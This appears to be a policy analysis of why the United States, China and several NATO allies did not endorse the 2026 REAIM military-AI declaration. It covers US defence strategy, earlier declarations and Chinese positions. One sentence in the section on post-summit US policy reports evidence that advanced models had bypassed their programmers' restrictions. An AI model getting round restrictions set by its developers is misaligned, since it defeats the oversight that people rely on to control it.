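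If this were the main cause, the governments that depend most on American protection should have been the most reluctant. That was true of Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russian territory and rely heavily on the United States to deter an attack. But other countries in a similar position endorsed the declaration. Ukraine did so on the first day, while fighting a war in which American intelligence and weapons matter a great deal. So did South Korea, where American troops are stationed. Australia, Japan and the Philippines, which also have defence treaties with the United States, endorsed it too. So did Denmark, which had perhaps the most to fear from a further quarrel because Greenland is part of its kingdom.

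Bad relations with Washington can also make governments more likely to support the declaration. A country that is less sure of American support has more reason to work with other middle powers, as Horowitz and Kahn recommend. The Netherlands and Spain, both NATO members, continued REAIM without American leadership, and most of the alliance eventually supported the result.

Transatlantic tensions may explain the timing of endorsements better than the final list. A cautious government could have held back in February, waited to see whether Washington objected to the declaration, and joined in the spring. The ten late endorsements are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with slow paperwork. Even if every missing NATO member stayed away because of these tensions, that would explain only eight of the 24 departures since 2023. The others include Kuwait and Mongolia, which had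 no obvious reason to drop out over a dispute about Greenland.

### Unease about more concrete commitments

The seven missing European allies may have had reasons that predate the current tensions. In November 2022, governments met in Dublin to endorse another non-binding declaration, on protecting civilians from explosive weapons in towns and cities. INEW (2022), an international network of campaign groups on the issue, recorded 82 endorsing countries, including all but six of NATO's 30 members at the time. Those six (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Poland) are also missing from the A Coruña list, and Slovakia is the seventh missing ally. If the two groups of absentees were unrelated, they would probably share only one or two countries.

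The United States endorsed the Dublin declaration, and INEW credits the American decision to attend with bringing in other allies, but the six still stayed out. They could therefore have stayed out in 2026 even without a breakdown in transatlantic relations, although such a breakdown may have made the decision easier.

Three months after Dublin, the same six countries endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. The Dublin declaration asked armed forces to restrict how they use certain weapons, whereas Harjani describes the Call to Action as very broad and mainly aimed at encouraging further dialogue. The six governments accepted a general statement about military AI but declined two texts that dealt more closely with military practice. This fits Yasmin Afina's remark that countries are uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

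It is less clear why these governments in particular should be uncomfortable. A country preparing for a war with Russia may not want critics to measure its new weapons against a published checklist. In 2025, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which suggests a general wariness of limits on their defences. But Finland made the same decision about mines, has a much longer border with Russia than any of them, and still endorsed Pathways to Action. For Montenegro and North Macedonia, which are small and far from Russia, a shortage of officials to examine the text seems at least as likely an explanation.

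The Seoul document, the Blueprint, is a useful check on this explanation because it was already more specific than the first. Government representatives in Seoul called it more "action-oriented", according to Lee, yet the number of endorsers rose from 57 to 61, so more detail does not always reduce support. However, the Blueprint mostly committed its endorsers to further discussion of testing and training, so a cautious government could accept it without changing much. A better test would be whether the seven European absentees endorsed it. If they did, either the extra detail of the 2026 text or the loss of American support must have put them off. If they did not, they had left before either happened.

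The added detail, such as the firmer request for legal reviews of weapons, could deter a government outside Europe. Harjani points out that only a few countries have the capacity to review new weapons, and that AI is especially hard to review because it is a general-purpose technology and not a countable object like a missile. He also expects such initiatives to be difficult in Southeast Asia because governments there prefer not to interfere in each other's affairs. A ministry without weapons lawyers might reasonably hesitate to promise reviews. But Malta, Panama and Ghana endorsed the declaration, and none of them is likely to have a large staff for this work.

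### The delay and the United Nations

Another possible cause is the delay, which RSIS thinks made REAIM lose momentum. Harjani had already noted in January 2025 that nobody had announced a host or date for the next summit, which left the future of the process uncertain.

The length of the wait can't have been the problem, though, because support grew between the summits in The Hague and Seoul, which were almost 19 months apart, and A Coruña came only 17 months after Seoul. If the delay did harm, it was probably because of events in the meantime. A summit in the autumn of 2025, for instance, would have taken place before the worst of the Greenland dispute.

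Some governments were just slow to sign, which explains part of the shortfall on the closing day. The declaration had 26 fewer endorsers than the Blueprint that day, and ten more governments joined by July. But that still left it 16 behind after five months, and the governments that had not joined by then were probably not just waiting for a minister's signature.

Some observers think that states see less need for REAIM now that the UN General Assembly has taken up military AI. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves and meant them to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries. Their sponsorship is good evidence that the two processes were not set up as rivals, but weaker evidence that other governments don't treat them as alternatives. A foreign ministry with two people working on disarmament may choose the forum where every state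 has a seat, regardless of who sponsored the resolution. Harjani, who co-wrote the RSIS commentary, had argued in 2025 that the UN resolution pointed to "potential alternative pathways" rather than more REAIM summits.

This explanation would account for the departures in the Arab world, Africa and Asia better than transatlantic tensions do. But the evidence is mostly circumstantial, and the timing doesn't always fit. China and Malaysia stopped endorsing REAIM documents in Seoul in September 2024, two months before the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed its first resolution on military AI. And Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama and Senegal, none of which were on the 2023 list, endorsed the text in 2026 despite the UN process.

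## The United States' case against international declarations on military AI

The United States does not seem to have explained publicly why it did not endorse the A Coruña declaration. The Reuters report in Dawn gave reasons for other governments' hesitation but quoted no American official. RSIS and Horowitz and Kahn discussed the American position in the weeks after the summit, but neither cited an official reason. Any account of American motives is therefore an inference from what US officials have written about related matters.

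Three documents from the months before the summit are the best evidence of the American case against declarations like Pathways to Action. In autumn 2025, American diplomats explained at the UN why they had voted against a resolution on military AI. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued an AI strategy, and on 23 January, 12 days before the summit opened, it issued a new National Defense Strategy. Together they make a fairly coherent case, although parts of it apply better to a UN process or a treaty than to a declaration.

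### Fear of a "global governance regime"

The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024 and against the second in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States warned that the 2025 text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and over American forces. It called any attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and predicted that it would stifle innovation. It also thought such an attempt unnecessary, arguing that the United States was already the "gold standard" because its armed forces were the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for military AI.

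This overstates the resolution, since three days of informal exchanges in Geneva are far from control over anyone's army. But the diplomats were objecting to where the process might lead, and they had some grounds for that. The UN Secretary-General had already recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Just Security, which is sympathetic to REAIM, wrote that the Geneva meeting appeared to prepare the way for an open-ended working group, a UN forum in which every member state can take part. A government that doesn't want such talks will find it easier to object before they begin.

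It is less clear that the objection extends to REAIM, which is not a UN body and has no power over anyone. In the same explanation, the diplomats said they welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", a description that fits a REAIM summit. But Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the General Assembly, recorded another, broader American statement at the same UN session as rejecting efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies".

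REAIM also has close ties to the UN track, because its founders sponsored both resolutions. Paragraph 3 of Pathways to Action notes the adoption of both, citing them by number. By endorsing it, Washington would have put its name to a text that refers, without criticism, to a resolution it had opposed a few months earlier.

That would have been awkward, but American diplomats had dealt with a similar problem before. In the explanation of vote, they also said that they had joined the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution but dissociated the United States from five paragraphs of the report behind it. They objected in particular to the report's mentions of gender and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Pathways to Action mentions neither, and the United States could have endorsed it with a similar statement about paragraph 3. Either it objected to more than that paragraph, or it did not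 think the declaration was worth the trouble.

### "Any lawful use"

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January suggests a wider objection. In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race and orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wants the latest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth names testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

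The strategy deals with responsible AI in one paragraph, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The paragraph is less about foreign policy than the heading suggests. Hegseth rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose makers' usage policies could limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was over the same issue.

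Just Security reads the phrase as a general policy that the law should be the only constraint on military AI. That stretches it slightly, since Hegseth was writing about contracts with suppliers, but the principle easily extends to international declarations. If the limits on American forces come from the Constitution, Congress, the president and the treaties the country has joined, a software company has no standing to add more, and arguably neither does a meeting of foreign ministers in Spain. Much of Pathways to Action consists of additions that the law of armed conflict doesn't expressly require, such as an audit trail and a familiarisation phase for operators.

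On this view, critics at home and abroad can hold a government to each item on a checklist, even a non-binding one. An American official could reasonably prefer to avoid that, especially for practices the department might want to change quickly.

The strategy conflicts with some paragraphs of the declaration more than others. Under paragraph 15, states should promote testing for defined uses and include it in their procurement rules. A 30-day deadline leaves testers little time to repeat their work for each new model, and the board could waive a test that only departmental policy requires. But the endorsers accept that requirements should be "proportionate to intended benefits and risks", so a government lawyer could probably reconcile the strategy with the paragraph.

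Paragraph 11 is harder to reconcile with US policy. It warns about AI that advances faster than anyone's ability to check it. Hegseth considers much the same risk and concludes that the department should accept it. A government that believes moving faster brings a military advantage would have little reason to endorse a warning about speed, whether or not that belief is correct.

### Promises that nobody can check

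In the foreword to the *2026 National Defense Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth criticises earlier governments for "self-congratulatory pledges to uphold cloud-castle abstractions like the rules-based international order". The strategy also includes the slogan about utopian idealism. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) summarises the approach as "flexible realism".

The strategy is evidence of how the department's leaders regard international pledges in general, but we can learn little about AI from it. DefenseScoop (2026) found that the word "technology" appears in only one sentence, about expanding the defence industry. The 2022 strategy referred to technology more than 70 times.

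Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made a more developed argument to a Senate committee seven weeks after the summit. In his testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), he argued that an arms control agreement must be verifiable and enforceable, since without both a government is "only pursuing the illusion of security". He also promised to reassess American participation in any agreement that constrains the country.

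DiNanno's main example was New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. It did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or any of China's. DiNanno argued that China used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal at a historic pace.

Pathways to Action fails both of DiNanno's tests. It provides for no inspections or penalties, and inspection would be difficult anyway. Inspectors can count missile silos from a satellite photograph, but they can't see from outside whether a drone waits for human approval before it fires, and a software update could change that overnight. Governments that took the declaration seriously would spend time and money on testing and records, which other endorsers could skip, perhaps without ever being found out.

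This is probably the administration's best argument, but DiNanno was describing treaties that limit weapons. Pathways to Action sets no such limits, so the United States could have endorsed it without giving up any system. Cheating also matters less when states promise to train operators or test software, because a state that skips the training mostly endangers its own troops and operations. The argument is stronger for paragraph 23, where states share information about their policies, because one state might share much more than it receives.

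The administration also does not insist on verification in all its dealings. In the National Defense Strategy, the department says it will seek a wider range of communications with China's armed forces, to prevent clashes and calm any that occur. The A Coruña declaration invites its endorsers to consider similar crisis communication. The administration apparently prefers to arrange it directly with Beijing, and expects to negotiate "from a position of strength".

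### The declaration that Washington wrote

The United States had itself written a declaration much like this one, which complicates all of these arguments. The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, the last day of the summit in The Hague. It was non-binding, and its final version had ten measures.

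American officials then spent a year recruiting support. The South China Morning Post reported in November 2023 that countries including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea had joined, but China had not. That month, Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, published by the Pentagon's news service, described the government as "leading global efforts to build strong norms" and put the number of endorsing states at 47. By the following March there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That is nine more than Pathways to Action had in July 2026.

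The two-day meeting in March 2024 had 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, a more extensive structure than REAIM has ever had between summits. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, and Austria, Canada and Portugal chaired the other two. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach, including the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted during President Trump's first term. In 2025, American diplomats cited those principles in arguing that no UN process was needed.

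The full group was due to meet again in 2025. According to Just Security, the process stopped when the administration changed.

The table below compares the American Political Declaration with Pathways to Action. The entries for the Political Declaration are based on passages in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* and on summaries in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* and by the Potomac Officers Club. The last column gives current American policy from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, four months after the summit.

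| Subject | US Political Declaration, 2023 | Pathways to Action, 2026 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Use in line with international law; legal reviews | The same, and human rights law by name | Compliance with applicable laws, policies and guidance |
| Human responsibility | A responsible human chain of command | States and individuals accountable; clear chains of command encouraged | Commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy |
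| Testing | Rigorous testing | TEVV in policy, doctrine and procurement | TEVV required; standard methods due within 120 days |
| Defined uses | Well-defined uses | Defined uses for which states have tested the system | Technology "optimized" for its intended use |
| Training | Training for personnel | Training and a familiarisation phase | A curriculum that includes AI's limitations |
| Records | Auditable systems | Audit trails and incident reporting | No explicit audit trail; systems must allow monitoring |
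| Unwanted behaviour | Safeguards to detect and avoid it | Consideration of the risk | Ability to take corrective action |
| Bias | Steps to minimise unintended bias | Recognition of the problem | A ban on embedding "ideological bias" |
| Other countries | Plenary meetings and working groups | Voluntary exchanges, visits and crisis communication | A strategy for telling allies about foreign AI threats |

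The two declarations overlap on almost every subject, and the American one was stricter on bias and unwanted behaviour. Pathways to Action goes further on incident reporting, national focal points, visits to facilities and crisis communication, and raises artificial general intelligence. But apart from incident reporting, its endorsers only undertake to encourage, explore or consider these things. Its content therefore explains little of the refusal. The administration would hardly have kept similar requirements in its own policy if a senior American official had strongly objected to audit trails or defined uses.

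The three texts differ most in the last row. In 2023 the United States wanted other governments to adopt common practices and set up groups to work on them. NSPM-11 orders the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing with allies findings about the threats that foreign AI poses. The memorandum contains nothing about agreeing with allies on how to test or supervise their own systems.

The reasons American diplomats gave at the UN do not easily explain the end of the Political Declaration. The declaration was outside the UN, Washington had drafted it, and it gave no international body control over anything. Partisanship may be part of the explanation, since the declaration was a Biden administration project, and in NSPM-11 Trump also cancelled Biden's memorandum on AI and national security.

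Bureaucratic change may be another part of the explanation. The State Department's arms control bureau published the US political declaration on military AI, according to a footnote in the law journal note *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. DiNanno testified that the department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in a July 2025 reorganisation. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats now handles dangers from AI, and its tasks include "promoting American AI security as the international gold standard". That task suggests a different idea of leadership, in which other countries adopt an American standard without a working group where they could amend it.

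### From the June memorandum to December

American policy has changed somewhat since the summit. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) contrasts the administration's early enthusiasm for removing rules with two June 2026 directives, an executive order on AI security and NSPM-11. He attributes the shift partly to evidence that advanced models had bypassed their programmers' restrictions, and partly to new models that are very good at finding software flaws.

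*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by two former officials, Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen. Horowitz, who also co-wrote the commentary on A Coruña, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says that Biden's officials relied on a civilian standards body for voluntary testing and pressed for shared international norms, whereas the new approach brings testing inside the security agencies and makes assurance a condition of contracts.

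NSPM-11 and the January strategy are in some tension. Trump requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including TEVV, while Hegseth wants testing to stop holding up deployment. Trump did not withdraw the strategy, but he ordered the department to bring its policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons, into line with the memorandum. Outsiders will rarely see how officials balance the two in practice.

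On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the administration's own set of voluntary, non-binding commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

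The accord shows that the administration sees some value in voluntary commitments. The administration can argue that the accord differs from Pathways to Action because outside auditors will provide a check that Pathways lacks, and because the promises come from companies under American jurisdiction. But the accord concerns how companies manage AI and does not commit the American armed forces to anything.

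Trump took a similar line in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Pathways to Action is not regulation, so these remarks don't strictly rule out a later endorsement. But the United States was still not on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list in July, and nothing Trump said in November pointed to an endorsement.

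Some international texts suit the administration. The New Delhi Declaration, issued at a civilian AI summit in February 2026, stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk, an American outlet on government technology, noted that this framing matched the administration's positions. Pathways to Action, by contrast, left out the Blueprint's reassurance about innovation. Restoring that line and removing the reference to the UN resolutions would have met two of Washington's stated concerns with little effect on the rest of the document.

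The Pentagon has been reorganising to use more autonomous systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

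### What critics think the refusal costs

Critics argue that the United States has given up influence over norms it used to write. At the March 2024 meeting, officials from 60 countries worked through an agenda based largely on Pentagon practice. In A Coruña, the hosts and their partners shaped the text, and the United States took little part. Just Security calls this a "paradigm shift" for REAIM and argues that it makes a global norm harder to achieve.

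The loss to the United States itself is easy to exaggerate, because the declaration is not binding. The loss would become more serious if the endorsers turned the text into rules. Twenty-four NATO members have endorsed its paragraphs on shared understandings and on testing in procurement. If their defence ministries agreed on what counts as adequate testing, American companies that wanted to sell to them would have to meet a definition that American officials had no part in writing.

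The United States also loses a chance to share practice with other armed forces. Horowitz and Kahn warn that armed forces are deploying AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if they have any, and with no opportunity to learn from each other. The danger for Washington is greatest when it fights alongside allies. For example, if an American system sends a proposed target to a Dutch officer in a joint headquarters, the officer's government will want to see the system's test results, because it has promised to use such software only for purposes it has been tested for. Working groups on assurance and accountability were a natural place to agree on how to exchange those results. Horowitz has a stake in this argument, since he was a senior Pentagon official while the Political Declaration was being developed, but his point doesn't depend on who designed the forum.

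Trust is a further problem because it affects how allies interpret the phrase "any lawful use". Horowitz approves of the language on accountability in NSPM-11 but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. Just Security cites Trump's statement that he does not "need international law". An ally that takes the remark literally will be less reassured by a promise to stay within the law, and an American endorsement in A Coruña would have been an easy way to offer some reassurance.

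The administration would probably answer that influence comes from building the technology. NATO already uses an American targeting system, and Just Security acknowledges that much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. Allies that need to know how a system performs can ask the United States directly or through NATO, without a summit.

The United States could also repeat a criticism that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made of the Political Declaration in 2024. The Blaze reported that Montgomery called its members "a hodgepodge of nations" and said the countries whose military AI should worry Americans most had not joined. This criticism applies at least as well to A Coruña, where Russia was absent and China did not endorse the declaration.

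That answer is persuasive about rivals, because Washington won't learn much about Russia or China from a declaration that includes neither. It is weaker about allies. Direct channels work well for a large ally with its own laboratories and a staff in Washington, but they do less for a small ministry such as Ghana's or Panama's. Montgomery's own assessment was also more generous than the quotation suggests, since he thought it commendable that the State Department was continuing the discussions.

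Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the training and advice that such countries used to get through the Political Declaration. If it does, officers from those countries will learn how to test and supervise military AI mainly from Dutch, South Korean and Spanish instructors, using methods that the Pentagon helped to develop.

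## China's position and its record on military AI

China has called for international rules on military AI since 2021. It endorsed the first REAIM document in 2023, but not the second in 2024 or the third in 2026. The Trump administration distrusts global governance of AI, so the American refusal in A Coruña was not very surprising. The Chinese refusal is harder to explain, because China says it wants such governance and Chinese diplomats have proposed much of what is in Pathways to Action.

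### What China has proposed

In December 2021 the Chinese foreign ministry submitted the *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a review conference of the CCW. The ministry asked all countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It said that weapons should comply with international humanitarian law and stay under human control, and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also called for a "universal international regime" and an end to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, presumably a complaint about American export controls.

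In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a general statement that covers both civilian and military AI. It calls on countries to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

China's fullest recent statement is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, submitted to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025. The ministry lists five principles: prudence, a "people-centered approach", "AI for Good", agile governance and multilateralism. Agile governance means sorting systems by risk, managing each tier differently and responding quickly as the technology changes. The ministry proposes a risk-based testing system but leaves countries to write their own laws "based on their national conditions".

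A Chinese government white paper on arms control in November 2025 called for humans to take ultimate responsibility and again called for relevant weapons to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", according to the Arms Control Association.

The table compares the 2021 and 2025 papers with the A Coruña text.

| Subject | China's papers | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Humans bear final responsibility | States and individuals, not machines, bear it |
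| Human control | "Relevant" weapon systems under human control | Human judgement in decision support; no mention of human control |
| Testing | Assessment according to risk level | TEVV tied to defined uses |
| Training | For operators | For operators and commanders, with a familiarisation phase |
| Records | An accountability mechanism, without details | Audit trails and incident reporting |
| Military advantage | No pursuit of absolute advantage | Nothing |
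| Technology for poorer countries | Help from developed countries and no artificial barriers | Help and technology cooperation; nothing on barriers |
| Forum | A framework based on broad consensus, with a due role for the UN | REAIM as a complement to other processes |

China could have endorsed the declaration's provisions on responsibility, testing and training without contradicting itself. Its stated position on human control is stricter than the declaration's. The main parts of China's position missing from the declaration are the passages on military advantage and trade barriers, both of which are aimed at the United States.

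### Seoul and A Coruña

Ma Shengkun of the foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese delegation to the Seoul summit in September 2024. Ma said there that countries should respect each other's security concerns and avoid an arms race (Global Times, *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit*, 2024). China then declined to endorse the summit's Blueprint, although the document's call for military AI to be "ethical and human-centric" (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, 2024) was close to China's own phrase about people.

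The next day a Shanghai broadcaster asked the foreign ministry for details of the summit. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered that China had attended "upon invitation" and that its principles were well recognised by other parties. She did not mention the Blueprint, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). Global Times, a party-owned tabloid, accused Reuters of "hyping" the refusal but did not explain the refusal either.

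In A Coruña, Li Chijiang presented the same five principles. According to the Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' translation, China would continue to develop military AI, stay out of any arms race and "maintain policy transparency". The readout does not mention the declaration.

The foreign ministry's daily briefings don't explain the refusal either. The ministry published the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026* (2026) at 19:15 Beijing time (12:15 in Spain), before the summit's final statement. In the next day's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2026* (2026), reporters don't ask about the summit. The Chinese government does not seem to have given a public reason for either refusal.

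### The nuclear clause in the Blueprint

Just Security reports that China objected to the Blueprint mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. The article doesn't name a Chinese official as the source, and analysts offered other explanations at the time. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada thought China had opted out "likely for strategic reasons". Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that Beijing probably stayed out because it generally opposes signing multilateral agreements. Herman's explanation is weak, since China had endorsed the Call to Action 19 months earlier and belongs to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

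The nuclear explanation has some support. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, published as the Seoul summit ended, cited an earlier White House disclosure that China had refused to commit to limits. But in November 2024, two months after the summit, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The clause in REAIM's Blueprint is broader than the Biden–Xi text, because it also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision. Suppose satellites detect several flashes of heat, software combines them with radar data and reports that four missiles are approaching, and a president then decides whether to retaliate. This meets the Biden–Xi standard because a person made the decision, but it might not meet the Blueprint's, because nobody checked the software's conclusion before it reached the president.

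China therefore seems to accept that a human must make the final decision. It may have objected to the broader wording, or to the fact that the United States, France and the United Kingdom had written it. It may also not have wanted REAIM to deal with nuclear weapons at all, which would fit its general approach to nuclear arms control. On 5 February 2026, Lin Jian repeated that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being, because its forces are much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Later that month China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva that China judges arms control partly by whether it promotes strategic stability. He also blamed "certain countries" for keeping huge arsenals in pursuit of absolute advantage (Shen 2026, *中国裁军事务大使沈健在2026年裁军谈判会议高级别周全会的发言*). China thinks the largest nuclear powers should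 act first, so a clause that applies equally to all nuclear powers is awkward for it. But the clause would not have limited China's arsenal, and Pakistan, a nuclear-armed partner of China, endorsed it.

Whatever the clause contributed in 2024, it can't explain what happened in A Coruña, because REAIM's 2026 text says nothing about nuclear weapons.

### Why China stayed out of a text without the clause

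Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, a newspaper of the city's party committee, offered several reasons after the summit why China did not sign. They are Jin's own, not the ministry's. According to Geopolitechs' summary of the article, Jin wrote that China doubted vague terms such as "responsible use", saw nothing in the declaration to offset the lead of countries that had adopted military AI early, and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and wanted freedom to develop and deploy its own systems, and that both China and the United States saw the declaration as incomplete and of little practical value.

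Some of these reasons conflict, because a declaration too vague to matter should not restrict what China can develop. They are compatible only if Beijing worried that critics would use the vague terms to condemn Chinese weapons. That is possible, but Jin does not argue it.

It helps to check each candidate explanation against all three of China's decisions and not just the most recent one.

| Possible reason | Endorsed in 2023 | Declined in 2024 | Declined in 2026 |
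|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear clause | Fits, as there was no clause | Fits | Does not fit |
| Preference for the UN | Poor fit | Partial fit, as the UN had not yet taken up the subject | Fits |
| Distrust of texts by American allies | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |
| Unwillingness to commit without the United States | Fits | Does not fit, as the United States endorsed | Fits |
| Unease about specific commitments | Fits, as the text was general | Partial fit | Fits |

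China's preference for the UN is genuine and long-standing. When it held the presidency of the Security Council in May 2026, it convened a high-level meeting on strengthening the "UN-Centered International System". It had chosen similar themes for its presidencies in 2015, 2018, 2021 and 2025 (Foot, 2026, *Beijing's Perspectives on a UN-Centred Global Order*). At the UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called for a consensus-based framework with universal participation (Fudan University, 2026, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*). China can also expect more sympathy from developing countries at the UN than from the declaration's mostly European endorsers.

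But China already preferred the UN when it endorsed the Call to Action, and it has never treated the UN as the only acceptable forum. In its 2025 submission, the foreign ministry welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties". REAIM might qualify, although Beijing may not regard a summit series that left out Russia as inclusive. China's preference for the UN gives it a respectable reason not to endorse REAIM documents, but does not prevent it from endorsing them.

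Chinese distrust of Western rule-making also predates the refusals. Shortly after the summit in The Hague, Zhu and Su (2023) argued in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), that the United States and Europe were using "soft rules" to build their own advantage. Soft rules are non-binding norms like those REAIM produces, and China had just endorsed one. The Chinese government has since complained more broadly about blocs. In August 2026, reporters asked Lin about an American plan to tell members of a US-led AI partnership that they could not also belong to duplicate initiatives. Lin replied that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" and that countries could choose their own partners, according to People's Daily's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

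In A Coruña, though, the United States had largely stepped back, so the text should have looked less like an American project than the earlier ones. China has also endorsed Western-hosted declarations on civilian AI, so the host's alliances evidently matter less to Beijing when China's armed forces are not involved. It joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in November 2023 and endorsed the closing statement of a Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign.

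The Paris example also counts against the idea that China won't make a promise unless the United States makes it too. That reluctance would be more reasonable for military commitments. Jin describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint, but each does better by breaking the rules whatever the other does. An army that published its review methods while its rival kept silent would give away information and get none back. But Pathways to Action lets each government withhold whatever it thinks would harm its security, so this risk was small. The explanation also doesn't account for China's decision in 2024 to stay out of a text that Washington had endorsed.

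With the United States absent, China could have endorsed the declaration and presented itself as the responsible great power to many European governments that were quarrelling with Washington. Endorsement would have imposed no legal obligations. Before the summit, Just Security had described China as "rather unlikely" to step up in this way. Either the Chinese government expected little benefit from endorsing or it objected to something in the text.

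The added detail could have discouraged China from endorsing the later documents, because a government that publishes little about its armed forces may not want to give outsiders a list of questions to ask about its audit trails and legal reviews. This is the only explanation in the table that fits all three decisions reasonably well, but three decisions are not many, and the Blueprint was still fairly general. China was probably willing to endorse a loose statement from a forum it did not control, but its preference for the UN and its distrust of the drafters mattered more as the documents became more specific. The nuclear clause probably gave it a further reason to refuse in 2024.

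### Talks between Beijing and Washington

The November 2024 statement is the clearest joint commitment China and the United States have made on military AI. American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI in Geneva that May but announced no agreement. The two presidents did not define what human control requires or set up a way to verify the commitment. The Arms Control Association, in a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the commitment into practice.

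The statement has at least survived the change of president in Washington. In May 2026 the Trump administration told other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human "in the loop" to inform and execute the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This repeats the broader American formula, which China has not adopted. The two governments therefore agree that a person should decide on nuclear use, but not on how much of the preparation people should control.

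Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 4 February 2026, the day the A Coruña summit opened. Reporters asked Lin about the call the next day, but neither they nor Lin mentioned AI. By September, China's foreign ministry had said that American warnings about rapid AI development would only disrupt global governance efforts. The research firm Omdia thought that Beijing saw the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage. BriefTea's news summary of 20 September, *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, also reported that the presidents were due to meet the following week and were expected to discuss AI. It is unclear whether they agreed on anything about its military use.

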